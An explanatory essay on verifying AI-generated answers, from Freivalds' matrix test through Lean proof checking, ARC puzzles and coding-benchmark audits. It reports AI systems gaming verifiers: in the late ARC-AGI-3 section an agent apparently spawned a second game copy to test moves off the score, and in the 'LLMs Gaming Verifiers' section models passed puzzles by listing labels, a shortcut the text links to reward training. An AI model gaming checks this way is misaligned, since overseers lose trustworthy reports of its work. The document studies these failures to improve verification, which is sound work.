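How well a remainder test works depends on which mistakes the generator makes. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for matrix products that does not depend on the kind of mistake, because it uses its own random choices instead of relying on the errors to be random.

Multiplying two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, takes n³ multiplications of numbers by the schoolbook method. To check whether a matrix C is their product, Freivalds' test proceeds as follows:

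1. Toss a coin n times to fill a vector r with zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two resulting vectors are equal, and reject it otherwise.

Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes n² multiplications of numbers. One round does this three times, so it takes 3n². For n = 1,000, that is three million multiplications instead of a billion.

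A correct C always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a non-zero entry in some row i and column j. The test accepts C only if every entry of Dr is zero. We can toss the coin for the j-th entry of r last. The earlier tosses then fix the i-th entry of Dr except for one final term, which is either zero or the non-zero entry of D. The two possible totals differ, so at most one is zero, and the test rejects C with probability at least 1/2.

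A wrong C passes k rounds with probability at most 2^−k, provided each round uses fresh coin tosses. Twenty rounds bring this below one in a million. Repeating this test helps, unlike rerunning a fixed program, because each round uses a new vector. Passing ten rounds multiplies the odds that C is correct by at least 1,024, so even if a generator were right only 5 percent of the time, more than 98 percent of the accepted answers would be correct. The guarantee requires the verifier to choose the vector r after the generator has committed to C. It would not hold in a training run that reused the same few vectors, because a model could learn to produce wrong matrices that pass.

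Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan built a general theory of such tests in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their program checker takes a program, an input and the program's output. If the program is correct on all inputs, the checker must almost always accept, and if the output for this input is wrong, it must almost always reject. It may do either if this output is correct but the program fails on other inputs. The checker may run the program on other inputs, but its own work must take less time than solving the problem.

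Their checker for graph isomorphism shows why the extra runs are useful. Two networks are isomorphic if relabelling the nodes of one turns it into the other. Suppose a program returns "not isomorphic" for networks G and H, which leaves no relabelling to inspect. The checker tosses a coin to pick G or H, shuffles that network's labels, and runs the program on G and the shuffled network. A correct program returns "isomorphic" exactly when the coin picked G. But if the first output was wrong and G and H are isomorphic, the shuffled network contains no information about the coin toss, so the program's output matches the coin only half the time. The chance that a wrong "not isomorphic" passes k rounds is again 2^−k.

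### Puzzles and plans

Many puzzles state all their constraints. In graph colouring, for example, the task is to colour the nodes of a network with a few colours so that no two linked nodes match. A verifier checks the links and rejects the answer if any link joins two nodes of the same colour.

A verifier can check a plan by simulating it. In Blocksworld, a standard test for planning programs, a plan is a sequence of moves that a robot arm makes to restack blocks. Each move has preconditions and effects. For example, to lift a block, the arm must be empty and nothing may lie on the block. The verifier starts from the initial arrangement, checks the first move's preconditions, updates the arrangement, and repeats this for each remaining move. It accepts the plan if every move was possible and the final arrangement is the one requested.

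*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), by Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, proposes putting language models in a loop with such verifiers. The model generates a plan, which hard critics, which are programs, check for correctness. Soft critics, which may be language models, assess matters such as style. A controller puts the problems they find into a new prompt, and the model generates another plan, until the critics accept one or the attempts run out. Even with a weak model, the loop never returns a plan that breaks a constraint in the hard critics, though it may return no plan at all. Someone must also describe the preconditions and effects correctly, which the paper proposes that language models and human experts do together.

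The case for external critics came largely from experiments with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, found that GPT-4 solved 16 percent of graph-colouring problems in one attempt. When it criticised and revised its own answers, it solved 2 percent, because it usually rejected the correct colourings it had found. With a program as the critic, it solved nearly 40 percent. Asking GPT-4 the same question 15 times and having the program pick out a correct answer worked about as well, so most of the gain came from the program recognising correct answers rather than from its feedback.

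On Blocksworld, GPT-4 made the opposite error. In an earlier experiment by Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), it accepted 54 of 55 valid plans but also 38 of 45 invalid ones, a J of 0.14. Keeping only the plans it accepted would raise the share of valid plans from 55 percent to 59 percent.

These figures are now a poor guide to self-critique. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often fix their own mistakes in the process. In September 2024 the same research group reported that o1-preview, OpenAI's first such model, solved 97.8 percent of 600 Blocksworld problems in one attempt and without an external critic. It solved 52.8 percent when the researchers replaced the names of the moves and objects with unrelated words. The guarantee from a sound program still holds because it doesn't depend on the generator.

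### When the list of constraints is incomplete

Real tasks often state their constraints in prose, and a verifier can miss one. *VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to schedule 36 operations across several operating rooms. The rooms shared a single robotic scope, which could not be in two places at once. Neither the agent's scheduling program nor the checks it wrote for the program accounted for this, so the schedule passed the checks but failed the independent evaluation. More checks based on the same reading of the task would probably have missed the constraint too.

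VERAS, a control program around a coding agent, deals with this problem in two ways. First, checking programs called observers rebuild constraints from the task description and data, test the finished schedule against them, and record which kinds of constraint they cover. For example, an observer examined 33 timelines in a schedule of electric aircraft at a landing site and found no violations of release times, turnaround times, overlap or continuity of location. The record shows that this result applies only to those four conditions. Second, if the coverage is incomplete and time remains, another agent, without the first agent's history, searches the schedule for violations of the remaining requirements.

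VERAS, using GPT-5.4, passed 46 of 107 tasks on ORAgentBench, a set of planning and scheduling problems. The published result for the same model in OpenAI's Codex agent is 38. The gain was largest on the hard tasks, from 7 to 12 out of 34, while the score on medium tasks stayed at 16 out of 41. The gain may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks, because Ma and colleagues developed VERAS partly by inspecting its failures on this benchmark and didn't rerun Codex or equalise the computing effort.

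The full system passed five of six hard tasks in the original evaluation. When these six were rerun with parts of the system switched off, the system passed none without the second agent. This comparison probably exaggerates the second agent's importance, because the full system had done unusually well on these six, passing only about a third of all hard tasks in the original evaluation. If the full system had been rerun too, it might have passed fewer than five.

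A solution to such a task must satisfy the constraints and also come close to the best known result. VERAS found feasible solutions to 17 of the 34 hard tasks, but five of these were too far from the best known result to pass. A verifier can confirm that a schedule is possible by checking it against the constraints, but it needs something more, such as a proven lower limit on the cost, to tell whether the schedule is nearly as cheap as it could be.

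Some constraints are hard to express as a program. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits an instruction into separate constraints. A language model writes a short Python program for each constraint that code can test, such as whether a paragraph contains a certain word. A model judge decides the others, such as whether the tone is positive, and takes over any constraint whose program still crashes after several repairs. A solver then combines the verdicts according to the logic of the instruction, which may contain conditions and alternatives. Splitting the instruction shows the user which requirement failed and why. But a language model also lists the constraints, so any requirement it overlooks goes unchecked.

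### What a proof checker guarantees

In Lean, a person, a search program or a language model can write a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks it. Lean's chief architect points out in the talk *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) that users can also export a proof and check it with independent software. If the kernel works as intended and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's basic axioms and any others that the proof uses.

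The July 28, 2026 release notes for Lean 4.32.2 describe a kernel bug that let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement, including a false one. An independent checker called nanoda had a different bug, and Ramana Kumar, the researcher who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Developers have fixed both bugs.

Faults in the software around the kernel matter too, especially when a model trains against it. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a command called "apply?" could report success without the kernel checking the proof in the ordinary way. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) found that this bug was behind at least three of the published successes of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs. They recommend using patched versions and listing the axioms behind every proof. A tool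 called comparator helps by allowing only a conservative set of axioms, though it did not protect against the kernel bug of July 2026.

### When the formal statement differs from the problem

Bugs like these are rare. More often, the kernel checks a proof of the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret Lean proofs, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, and only an attempt to prove it would fail.

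Other translation errors make a problem easier. One formal problem about a sequence contained assumptions that could never all hold, and since anything follows from a contradiction, its proof was trivial. In another case, the formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős was weaker than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of the formal version.

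Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in five widely used Lean benchmarks. Their programs scanned 13 released versions, with 10,318 problems in total, and produced 4,833 findings, most of them warnings. For example, Lean defines division by zero as zero, and 2 − 3 as zero for natural numbers, so a statement that divides by n may be faulty if n can be zero. The programs issued a warning whenever they could not prove that a statement excludes such a case. In 398 instances they had mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. Half of these were in one benchmark, ProverBench, which contained 199 statements declared as axioms, so a model could "prove" them by citing them. Several of the 13 versions are copies of one another, and one statement can trigger several warnings, so the counts do not give an error rate.

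These faults can raise or lower a benchmark score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two models 20 problems with proven faults, and neither model solved any because the statements were unprovable. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. Weakened statements raise scores instead, and models solved fewer problems from the ProofNet benchmark after people repaired its weakened statements. If a benchmark has both kinds of fault, its overall score may look plausible because the two errors partly cancel.

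Software can find some unfaithful statements, but it is not yet a substitute for reading them. In *ProofPatch* (2026), automatic probes that search for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions flagged 47 statements, 45 of them correctly. Even with a looser criterion, the probes found no more than 8 percent of the unfaithful statements, because most of the others were true and consistent but about the wrong thing. A model judge can compare a formal statement with the original wording, but it raises many false alarms. In tests by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of the known errors, but only 24 percent of its alarms were correct.

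Translation errors also matter when a pipeline creates the formal statement automatically. Gupta and Joshi cite a pipeline that translates a model's answers into formal statements before proving them. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5 percent were correct.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, also pointed readers to Lean proofs, and about 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code.

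OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two relied (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel catches this kind of mistake, because a step with the wrong sign does not follow from the step before. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs by October 10, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

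For the papers with Lean code, the main question is which theorem the code proves. Xena counted 290 theorems with code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. In the other cases, a reader who wants to rely on Lean's kernel has to compare the formal statement with the paper and compile the code. As of November 12, nobody had done this systematically for the whole release, though Xena saw no reason to expect failures.

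*ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, lists similar criteria for important results: the statement should match a trusted version, the code should compile cleanly, the proof should establish exactly that statement, and an independent kernel should confirm it. These checks take very different amounts of work. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits in two lines, so an expert can check it at a glance and leave the proof to the kernel. Anthropic's Lean proof of the theorem runs to 13 million lines, and according to the Xena post, compiling it required a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

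The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is much harder to state. The statement in the company Axiom's Lean proof depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that its writer had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrongly defined group would probably have left a gap in the list and made the theorem false.

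## Testing a rule against worked examples

Some problems give only worked examples. The solver has to infer the rule behind them and apply it to a new input. A verifier can test the rule by running it on the examples.

The best-known problems of this kind are the ARC puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells per grid and ten possible colours. The solver must work out the one rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, allows two attempts per grid because some puzzles are ambiguous.

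### Running a candidate rule

In a small puzzle modelled on one of Chollet's, each input is a black grid of 3 by 3 cells with one grey cell in every row. In the output, each row is entirely red if its grey cell was on the left, yellow if it was in the middle, and green if it was on the right. The solver doesn't know this rule and sees only three examples.

The check has five steps:

1. The generator writes its candidate rule as a program that takes a grid and returns a grid.
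2. The verifier runs the program on the input of every example.
3. It compares each result with the correct output, cell by cell.
4. It keeps the program only if every cell of every example matches.
5. It runs the programs it kept on the new input, and their outputs are the possible answers.

Suppose the generator writes three programs. The column program colours each row according to the position of its grey cell, which is the correct rule. The row program always colours the top row green, the middle row yellow and the bottom row red. The mixed program colours a row green if its grey cell is on the right, and otherwise colours the middle row yellow and the outer rows red.

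| Grid | Grey cells, top to bottom | Correct rows | Column program | Row program | Mixed program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | right, middle, left | green, yellow, red | match | match | match |
| Example 2 | right, right, right | green, green, green | match | 3 of 9 cells | match |
| Example 3 | left, middle, left | red, yellow, red | match | 6 of 9 cells | match |
| New input | right, left, middle | green, red, yellow | match | not run | 3 of 9 cells |

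The verifier's check is only partial. It rejects the row program and keeps the other two, but one of these, the mixed program, gives a wrong answer on the new input. The mixed program fits the examples because none of them has a grey cell in the middle of an outer row or on the left of the middle row.

Some systems also give credit for partly correct outputs. *ARCANA* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) scores a program on each example by adding 1 for an exact match, 0.3 times the share of correct cells, and 0.1 times a measure of visual similarity. A generator can use partial credit to select which failed program to revise, but a grid with one wrong cell is still a wrong answer.

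Solvers that write and test programs are now among the strongest on ARC. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one in which several agents build and test programs independently, and another model inspects their solutions and revises the outputs. It scored 87.22 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, running offline on four graphics cards. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best result on the private test set in the 2026 competition was 91.25 percent. The winning score a year earlier was 24 percent.

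ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. At first, the best models scored below 1 percent. Faisal reports that by early December, Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard test setup with 81.2 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on that setup and 100 percent with an adapter that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next.

### How many wrong rules survive

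A pass is weaker evidence that a rule is correct when the generator could have proposed more wrong rules. Suppose there are 10,000 possible wrong rules, and each matches any one example with a probability of 0.05, independently of the other examples. A wrong rule then matches three examples with a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, so on average 1.25 wrong rules match all three. The figures in the table hold if the correct rule is also among the candidates and the solver picks at random from the rules that match every example.

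| Examples | Wrong rules left, on average | Chance of picking the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.25 | 57% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 97% |

One more example can turn a guess into near certainty. But real lists can contain far more than 10,000 rules. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) defines a programming language for grid puzzles, and one of its seven families of rules contains 88.4 million programs. At the same 5 percent, about 11,000 of these would survive three examples, and about one would survive six. The true number of competitors is smaller, because many programs that look different do the same thing.

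The 5 percent is also too kind to the verifier, since some wrong rules are nearly right and match most examples. A standard result in computational learning theory covers these too. Let |H| be the number of candidate rules, and call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of all inputs. A bad rule matches one randomly drawn example with a probability below 1 − ε. It matches n independent examples with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The chance that at least one bad rule survives is therefore at most |H|·e^(−εn). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

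n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For 10,000 rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the sum of the logarithms is 9.21 + 3.00, and n is about 122. With that many examples, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every surviving rule is right on at least 90 percent of inputs. Almost all of these examples are needed to eliminate nearly correct rules. If every wrong rule failed 95 percent of the time, as in the table, five examples would give the same confidence. The length of the list matters much less because only its logarithm enters the formula. With 88.4 million rules, n would be about 213.

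### Examples that resemble each other

ARC puzzles have a handful of examples, not 122, and the examples are not independent draws. Suppose every example is a square grid, and a wrong rule uses the grid's height where the correct rule uses its width. Height and width are equal on a square grid, so the wrong rule matches all the examples, however many there are. If 100 of the 10,000 wrong rules have a fault of this kind, all 100 match every example, which is 80 times the 1.25 calculated earlier.

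The learning-theory result still holds if the new inputs are also square, because confusing height and width doesn't change a rule's output on a square input. The result fails when the new input differs from the examples, as it often does in ARC. *Program Synthesis using Inductive Logic Programming for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2024) describes a program that solved two examples with horizontal lines but failed on the test grid, where the lines were vertical.

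Sometimes it is unclear which rule is correct. Other researchers have written two programs that generate new instances of the puzzle behind the grey-cell example, and Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) compare them in *PotARCin*. One program always makes grids of 3 by 3 cells. The other makes wider grids, divides each row into three regions, and picks the colour by the region that contains the odd cell. Both programs' rules fit every example, so the examples don't determine what should happen in a wide grid. Beger and colleagues stayed close to the original examples because a solver would have little reason to infer the wider rule.

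An ARC score alone doesn't show how often a program fits all the examples but fails the test. *MADIL* (2025), which describes a system that searches for short descriptions of grids, reports 21 training puzzles where this happened. The risk was higher when a puzzle had fewer examples and when the system allowed longer expressions, as the counting argument predicts.

Programs written by language models seem to do better. Nguyen and Trinh had a model answer a puzzle and then write a Python program. If the program reproduced the examples, they used its output as a second answer. They describe these second answers as highly precise. This is plausible, because a language model proposes a few likely programs instead of trying millions of unlikely ones. For example, if 30 percent of a model's programs are correct and 10 percent of the wrong ones fit all the examples, 81 percent of the programs that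 pass are correct.

### Choosing among the survivors

One remedy is to hide an example from the generator and use it only for testing. This catches a program that has just stored the visible examples. But if the generator works through a fixed list of rules, hiding an example doesn't change which rules match all three. The hidden example may also share the accidental feature of the visible ones. In the grey-cell puzzle, the mixed program matches all three examples, so it would pass whichever one was hidden.

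People who write puzzles can make a hidden example more informative. Nguyen and Trinh generated puzzles with six pairs of grids and compared the intended rule with up to eight similar rules and with every variant that changed one element of its program. They kept a puzzle only if each alternative was wrong on at least two of the six pairs, so that at least one visible pair would still rule it out if another were hidden. Twelve crude shortcuts, such as returning the input unchanged or copying an example's output, also had to fail. The generator found no set of pairs that met these conditions for 29 percent of the rules they tried. The conditions exclude only the alternatives that were checked, so a puzzle that meets them may still fit other unintended rules.

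A second remedy is to prefer the simplest rule that fits. This works in the grey-cell puzzle, where the column program checks one property of each row and the mixed program checks two. It doesn't help with square grids, because a rule about height is as simple as a rule about width. Chollet did not expect the simplest fitting program to generalise well on ARC. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tested a related idea with a system that has no neural network and searches for the programs that compress the examples best. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation, far below the leading scores, at a cost of only $0.000035 per puzzle. The score doesn't show how much preferring simple rules helps, because a system can also fail by never finding the right program.

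A third remedy is to let the programs vote. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) groups programs by their output on the new grid and gives each output a weight:

weight = number of programs + c × average accuracy on the examples

The two outputs with the highest weights become the two answers. Suppose c is 10. Six programs that agree on an output but match only half the examples have a weight of 6 + 5 = 11, while two that agree on another output and match every example have a weight of 2 + 10 = 12. Voting helps if wrong programs make different mistakes. If most of them make the same mistake, such as using height in place of width, they agree on a wrong output and it wins the vote.

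*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) replaces the vote with model judges for this reason. The solver produces up to 29 candidates by reasoning in text, in images and in code. Three judges each read all the candidates' reasoning together, then give two points to their first choice and one to their second. The system submits the two grids with the most points. On the public evaluation set, this solved seven more instances than a majority vote would have. The full system scored 72.9 percent on hidden puzzles, against 54.2 percent for the best single model at the time, but most of that lead probably came from producing more varied candidates. The system failed on one public puzzle because all 29 candidates were wrong.

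The most direct remedy is to test the rule on new examples. Beger and colleagues tested models' programs on each puzzle's original grids, about 250 stored instances and 50 newly generated ones. Writing a program was one of five tasks for each rule, along with recognising valid pairs, inventing one, repairing a faulty one, and inferring an input from an output. Five models solved between 63 and 89 percent of the original puzzles but passed all five tasks on only 21 to 58 percent. Some of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass every task. A model that passed each task 85 percent of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44 percent of the time. The drop was much larger on 50 new handmade puzzles, where the models passed all five tasks on 1 to 8 percent.

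An ARC solver can't generate new examples to test its rule against, because that requires already knowing the correct rule. In *CodeARC* (2025), the solver has to reconstruct a hidden Python function, but it can get new examples by running that function on inputs it chooses. In one recorded case, a model's program passed all the given examples, but the benchmark then returned an input on which the hidden function raised an error and the model's program did not. The model used this counterexample to write a correct version.

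### Replaying recorded moves

The games of ARC-AGI-3 also let a solver collect its own examples, since every move shows what one action does in one situation. But extra moves can lower the score, which compares the number of moves the solver needs with the number needed by people playing the game for the first time.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that writes a Python program simulating a game as it plays. The program contains the agent's current theory of how the game reacts to each action and what counts as winning. A verifier replays all the recorded actions in the program and compares the predicted screens with the recorded ones. If they differ, the program is wrong and the agent has to revise it. A controller also prompts the agent at intervals to replace special cases with simpler, more general rules.

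When the agent has a plan, another helper program can carry it out one move at a time. It predicts the next screen, makes the move in the real game, and stops the first time the actual screen differs from the prediction. Each move is a new test because the agent commits to a prediction before it sees the result. The agent can also choose a move for which two theories predict different results, to avoid being misled by examples that all share one feature.

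The agent had one attempt at each of the 25 public games. It completed 15 with GPT-5.5, scoring 58.12 percent, and eight with GPT-5.4, scoring 41.29 percent. In an older version of the test setup, one agent appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try out moves that did not count towards its score. Rodionov closed that loophole and discarded the old results.

This first test did not show how much of the success was due to replay. In a follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov compared four versions of the agent:

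- The textual version describes the game in words, though it can still run code.
- The executable version must also maintain a program of the game.
- The simplification version adds the prompts to simplify that program.
- The verification version adds replay checks and ready-made templates.

Rodionov ran all four versions of the agent with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort. The verification version scored highest in all four settings, sometimes narrowly, and used substantially more resources. Requiring a program without the checks did not always help, since with GPT-5.5 the textual version scored higher than the executable one at both effort levels. The simplification prompts raised the score in three of the four settings. Using a stronger model or more reasoning effort often affected the score more than changing the version of the agent.

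With the later GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort, the textual version completed every public level with 41 percent fewer moves than the human baseline. The verification version also completed every level, both at that effort and at the next lower one. So a strong enough model can complete these public games without a compulsory replay check, though the games are older than GPT-5.6-sol and easier than the hidden ones. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of replay, because the verification version received the templates and the checks together, and Rodionov never tested the checks without the simplification prompts.

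Replay is only a partial check, even when every recorded screen matches. A program can reproduce 200 moves and still mispredict what happens when the agent opens a door for the first time.

### Answers that list the examples

A program can also fit the examples by storing them. *Searching Latent Program Spaces* (2024) points out that if there is no limit on a program's complexity, some program will fit any set of examples, whether or not it is related to the true rule.

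*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found that language models sometimes passed this kind of test on purpose-built logic puzzles without finding a general rule. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels every train as eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual verifier applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if every label comes out right. Some models just listed the labels ("train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound", and so on). In other cases, the answer looked like a rule but only identified the eastbound trains by their individual cars, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1, or car 1_1, or car 2_1". The verifier accepted these answers even though they were wrong, because the instructions had asked for a pattern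 in the trains' attributes.

To expose shortcuts, Helff and colleagues ran each answer on a second version of the puzzle in which every train and car had a new name. Colours, lengths and other attributes stayed the same. The rule about red cars still works on the renamed puzzle, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name. An answer that passes on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one is a shortcut.

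The puzzles came in four levels of difficulty, with 250 puzzles in each. The table shows the results for some of the models on the hardest level. The last column adds the genuine rules and the shortcuts, which is the score the usual verifier would report.

| Model | Solved with a genuine rule | Shortcuts | Score from the usual verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
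| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% |

The usual verifier would rank GPT-5 nano well above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 nano found almost no rules. The verifier accepted about three-quarters of GPT-5 nano's wrong answers. Extra reasoning led GPT-5 mini to produce more shortcuts. Across all four levels, it produced none at low effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because only models trained that way produced any. This comparison is not conclusive, since they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models with this training produced no shortcuts. Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B on the puzzles for about 500 steps, using the usual verifier to reward one copy and the renamed puzzles to reward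 the other. With the usual verifier, the reward began to diverge from the true success rate around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale by the end, while it stayed near zero with the renamed puzzles.

Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A model could still describe each eastbound train by its full set of attributes and join the descriptions with "or". That list would also pass on the renamed puzzle, because the attributes do not change. New trains that follow the same rule would be a stronger test.

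### Unit tests are worked examples too

A unit test pairs a chosen input with its expected output, so a set of unit tests is a set of worked examples for code. HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, consists of 164 short Python problems with a few tests each. Later researchers expanded the tests 80-fold, and Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered the measured success rates by up to 19.3 to 28.9 percent. The models' programs had not changed, so the drop came from programs that passed the original tests but failed on new inputs. The usual measure for HumanEval is the chance that at least one of several attempts passes, so more attempts give wrong programs more chances to pass.

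The examples can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11 percent of HumanEval's reference solutions had faults. A test that takes its expected output from a faulty solution can reject a correct program, so failing the test no longer proves that a program is wrong.

A correct program can also fail a larger set of tests, because the added tests may check for things the problem didn't specify. On MBPP, another collection of short Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3 percent of the programs that an extended set rejected. On inspection, only about half of those accepted programs were wrong.

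## Writing a verifier from the task description

When an agent fixes a bug or rebooks a flight, there is usually no answer key or set of worked examples to check the result against. Someone, often another AI agent, has to write a checking program from the task description. That program must accept every valid solution and reject everything else, whereas a solver needs to find only one valid solution.

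Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the repeated words in a text. One solution returns them in alphabetical order and another in order of appearance. If the description doesn't mention order, both are right, and a verifier that compares the output with one fixed list is too strict because it accepts only one of them. A verifier that only tests whether the output consists of words from the text is too lenient, because it also accepts a function that returns every word. If the description doesn't say whether "The" and "the" are the same word, the task is underspecified, and a verifier that accepts only one reading will reject some reasonable solutions.

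### Tests that programmers wrote for their own fixes

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, reuses tests from real software projects. Each problem starts from a bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report or request, along with the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the original fix and pass after it, along with older tests that should pass both before and after. The model is not given the tests, and its solution counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

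The programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, and a different fix may be just as good. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers flagged 61.1 percent of the 1,699 for tests that could reject valid solutions, according to *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for writing verifiers.

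Some unfair tests remained in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that o3, one of its reasoning models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

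In one of the problems, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code ignores type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the original programmers wrote as part of their fix. That name isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses a different name fails with an import error. Another problem comes from a change that fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

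The 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent, and the audit left out 362 problems.

An overly strict test can reward memory of the original fix more than programming skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly mention. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

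OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks with tests from the same kind of source. In July 2026 it withdrew the recommendation after auditing the 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. Agents then investigated each flagged task in its own code repository, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task. That review counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent. Most of the faults were of four kinds:

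- Overly strict tests enforce details of the implementation that the description doesn't mention.
- Underspecified descriptions omit a requirement that the tests enforce and that a solver could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions can pass.
- Misleading descriptions point the solver towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

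Low coverage, or too few worked examples, leads to false acceptances, while the other three faults mostly lead to false rejections. The two reviews differed most on low coverage. The engineers named it the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the review with agents. Both counts may be too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

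By then, the best models were passing 587 of the 731 public tasks (80.3 percent). If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. With 249 broken tasks, the minimum is 105. Some of these passes probably came from tests that checked too little, and others from models that guessed or remembered an unstated detail.

Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, draws on thousands of hours of work on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. He says many tests are too strict because their authors based the verifier on their own solution rather than on the task description. To catch underspecified descriptions, he suggests imagining two experts who each write a verifier from the same text. If the description is complete, any solution that passes one expert's verifier should also pass the other's.

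### How well models write verifiers

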